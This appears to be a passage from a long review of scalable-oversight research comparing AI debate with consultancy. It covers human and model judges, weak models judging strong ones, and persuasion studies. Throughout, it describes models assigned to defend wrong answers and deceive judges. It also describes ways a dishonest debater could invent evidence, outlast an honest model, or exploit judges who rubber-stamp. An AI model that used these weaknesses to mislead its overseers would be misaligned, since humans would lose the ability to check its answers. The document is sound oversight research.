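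Both protocols assume that correct answers to the subclaims imply the correct answer to the main claim. If that assumption fails, even a clear majority can support a wrong conclusion. For example, if the claimer lists 12 favourable studies and leaves out 50 unfavourable ones, every answer about the 12 may be right and the conclusion still wrong. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily recognise a valid way to split a claim and reject invalid ones, but that may be the hardest judgment in the debate when the judge doesn't understand the field.

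Some knowledge may have no stable argument. Barnes cites Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate a language without seeing any translations. Pfau proposes testing this with questions such as whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural. Pfau says it is unclear what would count as independent evidence of that.

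## People judging debates about texts they cannot read

Pfau's proposed test hides a textbook from the judge. Most debate experiments with human judges also hide a text, usually a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words. They omit most features of the provable protocols. Nobody splits claims into subclaims or follows one branch to its end, and the judge reads the whole exchange before picking one of two answers. These experiments therefore test whether an opponent helps a person find the truth, but not whether a judge could rely on one small part of the argument.

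### Stories, quotations and a consultant

The questions come from QuALITY, the reading test that Guan and Hou later used for training. From 2023 on, experimenters chose only hard questions, which most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. One debater defends the right answer and another defends a tempting wrong one. Because the stories are fiction, a judge who hasn't read them can't rely on general knowledge. The debaters can quote the story, and software marks exact quotations so the judge knows they are real.

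Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert. A coin toss decides whether that expert defends the right or the wrong answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, even if the answers only sound right.

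### From no benefit to 88%

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) ran the earliest of these experiments, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They paid 14 freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers in at most 500 characters, with one to three quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to answer each question and could look at the story during that time. The workers did better with the quotations than with the story alone, but adding the arguments did not improve their results further.

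In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments to test whether debate helps judges when the two sides can answer each other. They kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges and gave them five minutes. Judges who saw the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also saw arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. When judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure, both groups gave 4.9 right answers for every wrong one.

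Michael and colleagues held live debates in which the judge could read none of the story except what the debaters quoted. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each round the judge could ask questions and stated a probability for each answer. Each debater then wrote up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies.

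With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, the advantage disappeared. The judges' scores were worse than their accuracy suggests, because the scoring rule penalized confident mistakes. A judge who said "50%" and stopped immediately would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in human consultancies and both GPT-4 conditions.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from model debaters. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive. Exchanges lasted three rounds and at most 900 words. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 judgments on 47 questions. In the last row of the table, the judge is a language model.

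| Debaters and judges | Comparison | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, with 16 judges who could search the story | 74.8% with quotations but no arguments | 72.2% |
| People, with blind human judges | 74% with a consultant | 84% |
| GPT-4, with blind human judges | 80% with a consultant | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with blind human judges | 60% with the question alone, 78% with a consultant | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with a blind model judge | 48% with the question alone, 54% with a consultant | 76% |

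### Do more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate?

Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters would help the judge, though without training any of them to win. They held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision, and gave each a chess-style rating. The rating depends only on who wins, so a developer could compute it without knowing any right answers. Higher-rated debaters gained more from holding the right answer. When a debater argued against a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy rose with the debater's rating. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

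This is the most encouraging result for Irving and colleagues' hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but most of the evidence comes from model judges. The only evidence from human judges is a rough comparison, in which they did worse with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than with GPT-4-Turbo. People and models evidently find different things persuasive, since human judges did almost equally well with the two weaker debaters, while model judges had rated those two further apart than Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo.

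The rating also reflects skills other than persuasiveness. The choice of language model affected the rating most, and a stronger model also reads the story better and finds better quotations. So some of the rise in accuracy may come from better reading.

### Why the results differ

Parrish and colleagues' experiments made different comparisons from the later ones. In their two-turn experiment, the comparison group had the same quotations and could search the story, so any difference between the groups measured only what arguments add to quotations. In the later experiments, judges in the comparison groups had either only the question or a consultant who might be lying, so a debate could add far more.

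Length may matter too, since 500 characters is about 80 words and the later exchanges ran to 900 or 1,000 words. But Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds, and extra rounds did not help them. Interaction does not explain the difference either. Khan and colleagues found that people were equally accurate whether they could ask questions during a debate or only read it.

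The debaters' skill explains more. Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 debaters quoted only about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what they quoted had already been quoted. GPT-4 was also unconvincing as a consultant defending the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, and only 74% of the time when it defended the right answer. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore depends partly on how well the consultant can argue for a wrong answer.

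Selecting the best of 16 arguments can't be the whole explanation either, because Khan and colleagues also found that debate outperformed consultancy in a pilot with plain GPT-4 and no such selection. The difference may come from their prompts or judges. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have worked hard enough on their own prompts.

Both teams reviewed the wrong verdicts and recorded their causes. A verdict can have several causes, and a dash means the team did not report that cause.

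| Cause of a wrong verdict | Michael, debate | Michael, consultancy | Khan, debate | Khan, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest side used its evidence badly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| Honest side failed to answer its opponent | 21% | 0% | 26% | – |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% | – | – |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a lying consultant | – | 52% | – | 74% |

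When a judge in consultancy asks for contrary evidence and gets none, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it, and better consultants would make this problem worse. The most common failure in debate was that the honest debater missed the best quotation, which better debaters should do less often. Michael and colleagues consider this a reason for optimism, though they add that the dishonest side would improve too. Their percentages are based on only about 25 wrong verdicts for each protocol.

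### How much of the gain is retrieval

These errors suggest that the honest debater's main job is to find the passage that settles the question. In Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, too, quotations helped and arguments did not. Khan and colleagues tested a model judge with quotations alone, with arguments alone, and with both. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The arguments helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

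So part of the gain comes from retrieval, since the debaters supply text that the judge lacks, and a good search tool might supply some of it without any debate. But the amount of text can't explain the whole gain, because judges did better after debates even though human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% for human consultants. An opponent brings out passages that a dishonest consultant would leave out. Michael and colleagues also suggest that a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't.

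Both benefits depend on evidence that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer is right, and a judge who hasn't read the real one couldn't tell. The results are therefore good evidence for using debate on documents, records or data that software can authenticate, but much weaker evidence for using it across an ability gap, where the judge has all the material but can't follow it.

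### A consultant who must lie half the time

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the experimenters make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always agrees with the consultant will therefore be right only half the time. This largely explains why the model judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment was only 54% accurate, since *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that it agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time. In ordinary use, a model defends the answer it thinks is right, so a judge who always agrees with it will be right as often as the model is.

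Michael and colleagues' figures show how much this matters. Their judges were right 60% of the time with a lying human consultant and 74% overall, which implies about 88% with an honest one if half were honest. If the consultant had the right answer 86% of the time, the judges' accuracy would be

0.86 × 88% + 0.14 × 60% ≈ 84%,

the same as with debate. This assumes that judges would be no more trusting of a more reliable consultant.

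*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposes letting the AI system choose which answer to defend and training it to be as convincing as possible. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recommend open consultancy as a baseline in *Confirmation Bias*. They knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol with human judges had beaten a frontier model that chose its own answer. They add that even a weaker version, in which the model chooses its side but isn't trained to be convincing, has been hard to beat reliably.

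Experiments that assign a model to lie are still useful, because an honest model in open consultancy rarely tries to deceive anyone and so reveals little about how judges would respond to deception. A developer who wants accurate answers now should compare debate with open consultancy, but one who worries about a deceptive model also needs to know how well judges do when a model lies to them.

Another weakness of consultancy is that the judge hears only one side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) addresses this with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads two consultants who defend opposite answers without replying to each other. When each model speaks only once, the judge sees the same format as in a debate, and only the models' training differs. The models trained to win debates still led a model judge to more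 accurate verdicts than the consultants did, so hearing both sides can't account for all of debate's advantage in this experiment.

### Judges who have an opinion or trust the machine

Judges who know nothing about a story have no opinion to defend, and in 91% of Michael and colleagues' sessions the judge started with a probability between 45% and 55%. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people have opinions. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued from scientific sources for three rounds, either as two debaters or as one consultant with an assigned answer.

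| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's lead over consultancy was largest among mainstream judges, at 15 points, but about half of that lead arose because consultants made these judges less accurate. Mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. Among sceptical judges, the difference between the protocols was not statistically significant.

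The objection to assigned lies also applies here. In Rahman and colleagues' breakdown, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. Judges would therefore have done as well with a consultant that was right about 70% of the time as they did with the debates.

Recchia and colleagues studied a different bias, the tendency to believe a system that is usually right. They began with a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues partly credited people's skilful questioning. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts on factual questions, they found that conversations ending in a right answer had fewer human turns than those ending in a wrong one (4.5 against 5.6), and that people did best when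 they did not talk to the model at all.

The turn counts suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. Suppose a person knows 20 answers out of 100 and the model gets 75% of every kind of question right. With this strategy, the person scores 20 + 0.75 × 80 = 80, which is more than either would score alone, without catching any of the model's mistakes. Turn counts can't prove that people did this, since harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. The pattern was also absent from the QuALITY questions in the same experiment.

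Their own experiments used questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In a pilot with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who could talk with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read one-turn arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. The 73% does not differ significantly from the model's own score, so reading both sides gave no advantage over trusting the model.

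In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 75%.

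The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. Like a questioner's silence, finding nothing is good evidence only if the search would probably have turned up an error. Here it often wouldn't have. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggested research questions would lead a layperson toward the right answer. The main experiment had no opposing debater to look for contradicting evidence, so it doesn't test debate, but it does show a risk when judges already know the model's answer.

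People can learn when to distrust an adviser, but they seem to need to know the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with a language model. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to trust the model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the consistently right model persuaded them 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48%.

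Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after every debate, which would be impossible in real oversight, where nobody knows it. Khan and colleagues gave their judges no feedback after the initial training, and the judges still reached 88% accuracy. So judges do not seem to need feedback after every debate to judge well, at least when they have verified quotations.

### Debaters who out-persuade people

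Future AI debaters may be more persuasive than any person the judge has met. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, AI systems and human persuaders each used text chat to try to change strangers' views on British policy questions. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, 4.6 points less than the AI systems did.

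The debaters were still less persuasive than the AI after it had coached them. But when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length (about 50 words every minute and a half, instead of nearly 300 words at once), it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

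When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the same people again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would not protect a debate's verdict, since the judge decides as soon as the debate ends.

Each person in these experiments heard only one side, and the policy questions had no agreed right answer. The finding is therefore most relevant to consultancy, and adds to the evidence that a lone adviser can mislead people. Its implications for debate depend on whether the two debaters are equally persuasive.

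Two copies of the same model are equally skilled at persuasion, so the honest side can win if the truth is easier to defend. Khan and colleagues' results fit this. But equal skill doesn't guarantee that the honest side wins. If people can't tell false claims from true ones, and refuting a claim takes more words than making it, a liar could make more claims than an equally skilled opponent has room to answer. The honest side needs evidence that the judge can check, such as a marked quotation.

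When one side is more persuasive, the outcome may depend more on who is arguing than on who is right. Khan and colleagues' ratings from model judges give an idea of the size of the problem. GPT-4-Turbo stood 201 points above GPT-3.5, with both choosing the best of 16 arguments. By the rating formula, it should win

1/(1 + 10^(−201/400)) ≈ 76%

of debates between the two, averaged over which side has the right answer. Even if it won every debate in which it had the right answer, it would still have to win 52% of those in which it had the wrong one. A developer who sets an older, trusted model or a human expert against a new system could face a gap of this kind. Hackenburg and colleagues' tie suggests that strict limits on length would remove some of the stronger side's advantage, but they would also leave the honest side less room to explain what is wrong.

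## Weaker models judging stronger ones on code, logic and mathematics

In the story experiments, a debater could help the judge simply by quoting the right passage. In a debate about a computer program or a logic puzzle, the judge already has the whole problem and proposed answer, so the debaters' remaining advantage is their greater ability. Developers expect to face this ability gap themselves once their systems become more capable than they are. To study it, experimenters usually have a weaker language model judge stronger ones on tasks with known answers, so that they can score the verdicts.

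*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate, consultancy and a judge answering alone. The tasks included reading comprehension, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. Compared with the judge alone, debate helped when the judge could not see the text, but the results were mixed when the judge had all the material. In another version, the consultant or one of the debaters chose its own answer, and consultancy then did somewhat better than debate. The second debater still had to oppose that answer, even if it was right. Kenton and colleagues did not test letting both debaters take the same side.

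### A questioner who is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a debate protocol in which the claimer writes a solution to a problem. The questioner, which the paper calls the critic, works through the solution and declares whether it agrees. Each side then writes an opening speech and a rebuttal, without seeing what the other is writing in the same round. The judge then decides whether the solution is right.

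A useful criticism gives the judge something small to check. For a program, it might be an input that produces the wrong output, and for a puzzle, it might be a grid that doesn't fit the claimer's rule. The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments, describes the aim as replacing a large problem with a smaller one that is easier for the judge to check.

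The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the claimer defends its own solution with no questioner. Elasky and colleagues also tested two shorter formats, one in which the judge sees only the solution and one in which it also sees the questioner's opening but no rebuttals.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, used 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. In June 2026 they updated the post with more than 700 competition mathematics problems. The stronger model in each pair plays both claimer and questioner. The gap in ability between the two models varies a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone solved 62.5% of the puzzles and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, only 12.5%, while the two gpt-oss models solved 67.7% and 59.0% of the programming problems.

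Elasky and colleagues score judges by macro-F1 because most of the solutions are right, so a judge could get fairly high accuracy by approving everything. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the label "right" and one for the label "wrong". The score for "wrong" is high only if the judge catches most wrong solutions and raises few false alarms. If 60% of solutions are right, a judge that approves them all is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 37.5%, because its score for "wrong" is zero.

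### Where the questioner helped

The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in percent. The first model in each pair debates and the second judges.

| Task and models | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and questioner's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
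| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On code and puzzles, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points with the Gemini pair, 15.7 with the Opus pair and 14.0 with the larger Qwen pair. Debate made no significant difference with the other two pairs. The larger Qwen pair's gain depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved and the gain fell to 7.3 points, which was still highly significant.

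On mathematics, debate had mixed results compared with showing the judge only the solution. It gained about 5 points with the larger Qwen pair, made no difference with gpt-oss, and lost 5 points with the smaller Qwen pair. Debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points with the larger Qwen pair and 6.4 with gpt-oss, but consultancy was a poor baseline because hearing the claimer defend its solution made all three judges 7 to 11 points worse than seeing the solution alone. Much of debate's effect on mathematics was therefore to undo the harm of one-sided advocacy. On code and puzzles, debate beat both baselines by a wide margin with the three successful pairs.

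Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, endorsements of wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while rejections of right ones hardly changed. These figures appear to be shares of all verdicts, and only about a quarter of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, so its judge caught roughly 28 more of every 100 wrong programs. Elasky and colleagues care most about this kind of error because rewarding a model for a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning.

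Opus 4.5 was an exception. When judging alone, it tended to reject correct solutions, so the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of them. A questioner who is free to agree can help in this case too, by confirming a correct solution that the judge would have doubted.

Any second opinion might have helped as much, so Elasky and colleagues also gave the judge two independent consultants on the programming problems. This made no significant difference with the larger Qwen pair and made the judge worse with the smaller one. They did not run this comparison on the puzzles.

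### When a judge can use a criticism

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between pairs to two conditions. The questioner must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the questioner's points itself instead of treating them as testimony to summarise.

The first condition is that the questioner checks solutions better than the judge, which is different from checking solutions better than it produces them. Models are usually better at checking than producing, and that was true of every pair here. Stronger models that solved 60% to 74% of problems were 76% to 91% accurate as checkers. But the large gpt-oss model was slightly worse at checking than its small judge, and the questioner in the smaller Qwen pair was only 0.7 points better than its judge, so neither questioner had much to teach its judge.

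To test the second condition, Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts and recorded whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. When a questioner took part, the three judges that benefited from debate did their own checking in 91–100% of their correct verdicts. For the gpt-oss judge, the rate fell from 67–82% without a questioner to 16–31% with one, and for the smaller Qwen judge it fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. Given two opposed opinions, these two judges mostly reported what each side had said and picked one.

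Both conditions held for three pairs and failed for two, so it is unclear from these data whether either condition alone would have been enough. Elasky and colleagues describe the rule as a hypothesis supported by five pairs. The successful pairs were also the most capable, which might explain the results just as well.

It is also unclear how much the checking contributed. In all three successful pairs, judges who saw the questioner's opening ended up within three points of the questioner's own macro-F1. The June update reports that when the questioner was wrong, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it labels correctly, fell from 87.5% to 46.6% in the larger Qwen pair and from 90.3% to 56.4% for gpt-oss. Questions that mislead the questioner are probably harder for the judge too, so the questioner didn't necessarily cause the whole drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the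 judges were mostly rubber-stamping, even though the prompts told them to be critical.

This is consistent with the high rates of checking if a judge can confirm each step of the questioner's reasoning and still miss whatever the questioner missed. The judge and questioner in each pair also came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots. A questioner from another family might raise objections the judge would not have thought of, though the judge might also find them harder to follow.

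If the judge does little more than adopt the questioner's opinion, a developer could skip the judge and use that opinion as the grade. The reason to keep a judge is that the questioner might be dishonest, but these experiments did not test that case.

### A grading aid or an opponent

In the discussion of the post, a reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that a questioner who is free to agree, and whose reasoning both debaters can see, sounded to him like "a scaffolded grader" rather than an adversary. He accepted that open consultancy is a more realistic baseline, but thought research on scalable oversight has to test the adversarial case.

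The researchers agreed that their format is collaborative, and they plan to train models both in this game and in one where the debaters' interests are strictly opposed. In the collaborative version, the debaters would gain or lose points when they disagree and normally get nothing when they agree. If they agree on a wrong answer, both would lose points. This penalty is meant to stop them from agreeing whenever it is convenient, but it can be applied only if somebody finds out that the answer was wrong. Tests can show this for a program, but for the tasks that most need oversight, the penalty would depend on the same weak judge.

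The objection seems right about what the results support. They show that a stronger model's honest criticism can improve a weaker model's grading, which is useful by itself. But they provide little evidence on Irving and colleagues' hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because no model in the experiment had an incentive to lie.

The same reader worried that macro-F1 might favour debate unfairly. A judge who guesses at random scores higher by saying "right" half the time than by saying it 90% of the time, and consultancy pushes judges toward saying "right". The authors replied that, for the larger Qwen pair on code, random judges who approved solutions as often as the real ones did would score 49.8% for debate and 48.7% for consultancy, so this effect explains about one point of debate's 14-point lead. Plain accuracy also rose, though by less than macro-F1. It rose by 10.8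 points with the Gemini pair, 10.9 with the Opus pair and 7.6 with the larger Qwen pair on code. On mathematics, it rose by 2.5 points with the larger Qwen pair and 5.0 with gpt-oss.

In an earlier study, from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako compared debate with consultancy, with GPT-5-nano judging GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-4B judging Qwen3-8B. Debate did not meaningfully improve either judge's verdicts. They also tried having two models each propose a solution, but dropped the idea because a debater judged only on its own solution has no reason to discuss the other one.

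Elasky and colleagues chose code and puzzles because they could check the verdicts. They hope eventually to grade research proposals and experimental designs. In a research note from November 2026, debate was tested on checking research code, a task closer to that goal, and gave little or no gain over a judge working alone.

### Letting the debaters settle it themselves

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, go further in the collaborative direction. They borrow from human mediation, in which a mediator helps two parties reach agreement instead of deciding who is right. Their protocol starts with two models that have given different answers to the same question:

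1. Each model writes an argument for its answer.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, meaning the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
3. Each reconsiders how confident it is, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. The exchange ends when the models agree, or after five turns. The judge then reads it and answers the question.

In debate, each model must defend its original answer for five turns. In double consultancy, the models write five turns of arguments independently and the judge reads both sets. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Gemma-3-4B, also answer without help.

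The test paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. It used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level, on which one model in the pair was right and the other wrong. "Better model alone" is the accuracy of whichever model in the pair was right more often.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
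| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better model alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

With debate, the judges scored 49.2%. Tossing a coin between the two models' answers would have scored 50%, since one of the two was always right. Most of debate's large gain over the judge alone therefore comes from narrowing the options. On average, these judges learned nothing useful from the debates, and they did better when the two models wrote without replying to each other.

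Disagreement resolution did better than debate, but it left the judge with almost nothing to decide. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in a separate count GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. The result therefore depends on which model changes its answer. GLM and Kimi seem to have settled on the better-supported answer often enough to beat either model alone. With GPT-4o and Claude, the protocol did worse than double consultancy and much worse than always trusting Claude, though to do the latter a developer would have to know in advance that Claude was the better of the two.

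Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason honestly. They say a dishonest model would make both protocols similarly vulnerable, but this seems too generous to their own protocol. A dishonest model could stick to its answer until the honest one gave in, and the judge would then see two models agreeing. In a debate, the honest side keeps arguing, so the judge can at least see that the answer is disputed. Honest models can also agree on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap.

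Disagreement resolution beat debate only with the weakest judges. When judges were ranked by how well they answered alone, disagreement resolution led by 6.3 points in the weakest group, but debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points in the two stronger groups. These results, which cover only GPT-4o and Claude, suggest that a judge needs some skill of its own to learn anything from two opposed arguments.

### People gained where small models lost

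*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models as judges of the same debates. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known developments in science and technology, such as research on mirror life. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges answered before and after each debate, which showed how many changed their minds in each direction.

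| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant, but the drop for Sonnet was not. Neither was the change for people under consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The starting points explain part of this contrast. About half of the people began with a false belief about the general topic, and as a group they were right less than half the time, so they had more room to improve. The models mostly knew the answers already. A debate gives the true and false statements equal space, which helps a judge who leans toward the false one but may mislead a judge who is already right 85% of the time. Gemma ended close to 50%, about what one would expect if it could not tell which side had the better argument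 and let the debate override what it knew.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human oversight and doubtful for weaker AI judges. The conclusion about human oversight needs some caution, because people ended at 57.6%, not far above chance on two-option questions. But the results for small models agree with those of Jiang and colleagues, who also used Gemma-3-4B, and are a warning against replacing human judges with small models during training.

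### How success depends on the gap in ability

So far, each experiment compares a few fixed pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to predict the outcome for any pair from how capable the two are. They give each model one chess-style rating for its skill as a judge and another for its skill as a debater. If the judge's rating is J and the debaters' is D, the judge picks the right side with probability

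p = 1/(1 + 10^((D − J)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%.

They then relate these ratings to general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expect the game rating to be flat below some level of general ability, because the model cannot play the game at all. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows, and then it is flat again.

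For debate, about 14 models argued and judged over three rounds, with 20 questions from each of four datasets. On questions about common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with general ability, while the debaters' rating stayed level. A level rating is plausible for debaters, because a more able model argues better for both the true and the false side. It would mean that strengthening the debaters neither helps nor harms the judge much, and that success depends mainly on how good the judge is. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, however, neither rating rose much with general ability.

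When the gap is large, a developer could cross it in steps. A trusted model would oversee one slightly stronger, which would then oversee the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose both ratings rise one point for each point of general ability, the strongest system is 500 points more able than the first judge, and it starts 300 points ahead in the game. A single step succeeds with probability 15.1%. Two equal steps leave a lead of 50 points at each, for a total of

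0.429 × 0.429 ≈ 18.4%.

With three steps, each step is more likely to succeed, at 54.8%, but all three succeed only 16.4% of the time, so two steps are best in this case.

From the lines they fitted for debate, Engels and colleagues estimate a success rate of 51.7% across a general gap of 400 points. A judge who tosses a coin wins half the time, so at this gap the judge gets almost nothing from the debate. In a single step, 51.7% would correspond to a lead of only 12 rating points for the judge. Their estimates for three other oversight games are much lower, from 9.4% to 13.5%, but a coin toss almost never wins those games, so the comparison makes debate look more effective than it is.

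The number is also an extrapolation. The most and least capable models in the study were 274 points apart, so it included no gap of 400, and Engels and colleagues assume that the lines continue straight beyond the data. All the models date from early 2025 or before and were prompted to argue a side. The debater's line might rise for a model trained to win debates.

Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a judge's general ability only roughly predicts whether debate will help it. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight but gained a lot from a questioner, while the gpt-oss judge, whose ability was much closer to its debaters', gained nothing. Debate seems to help when the judge is strong enough to follow and check a specific objection but would not have found it alone. A judge that already checks as well as the questioner has little to gain.

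### What extra rounds buy

In the protocols with proofs, each round narrows the dispute. The experiments here used free-form debate, which doesn't force the debaters to narrow anything. A rebuttal adds text to an exchange that the judge still has to weigh as a whole. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this format.

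Elasky and colleagues found almost no benefit from the rebuttals. For the three model pairs that gained from debate on code and puzzles, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. On mathematics, the judge in the smaller Qwen pair scored five points lower with rebuttals than with the opening alone. This matches what Khan and colleagues found with model judges and hidden stories.

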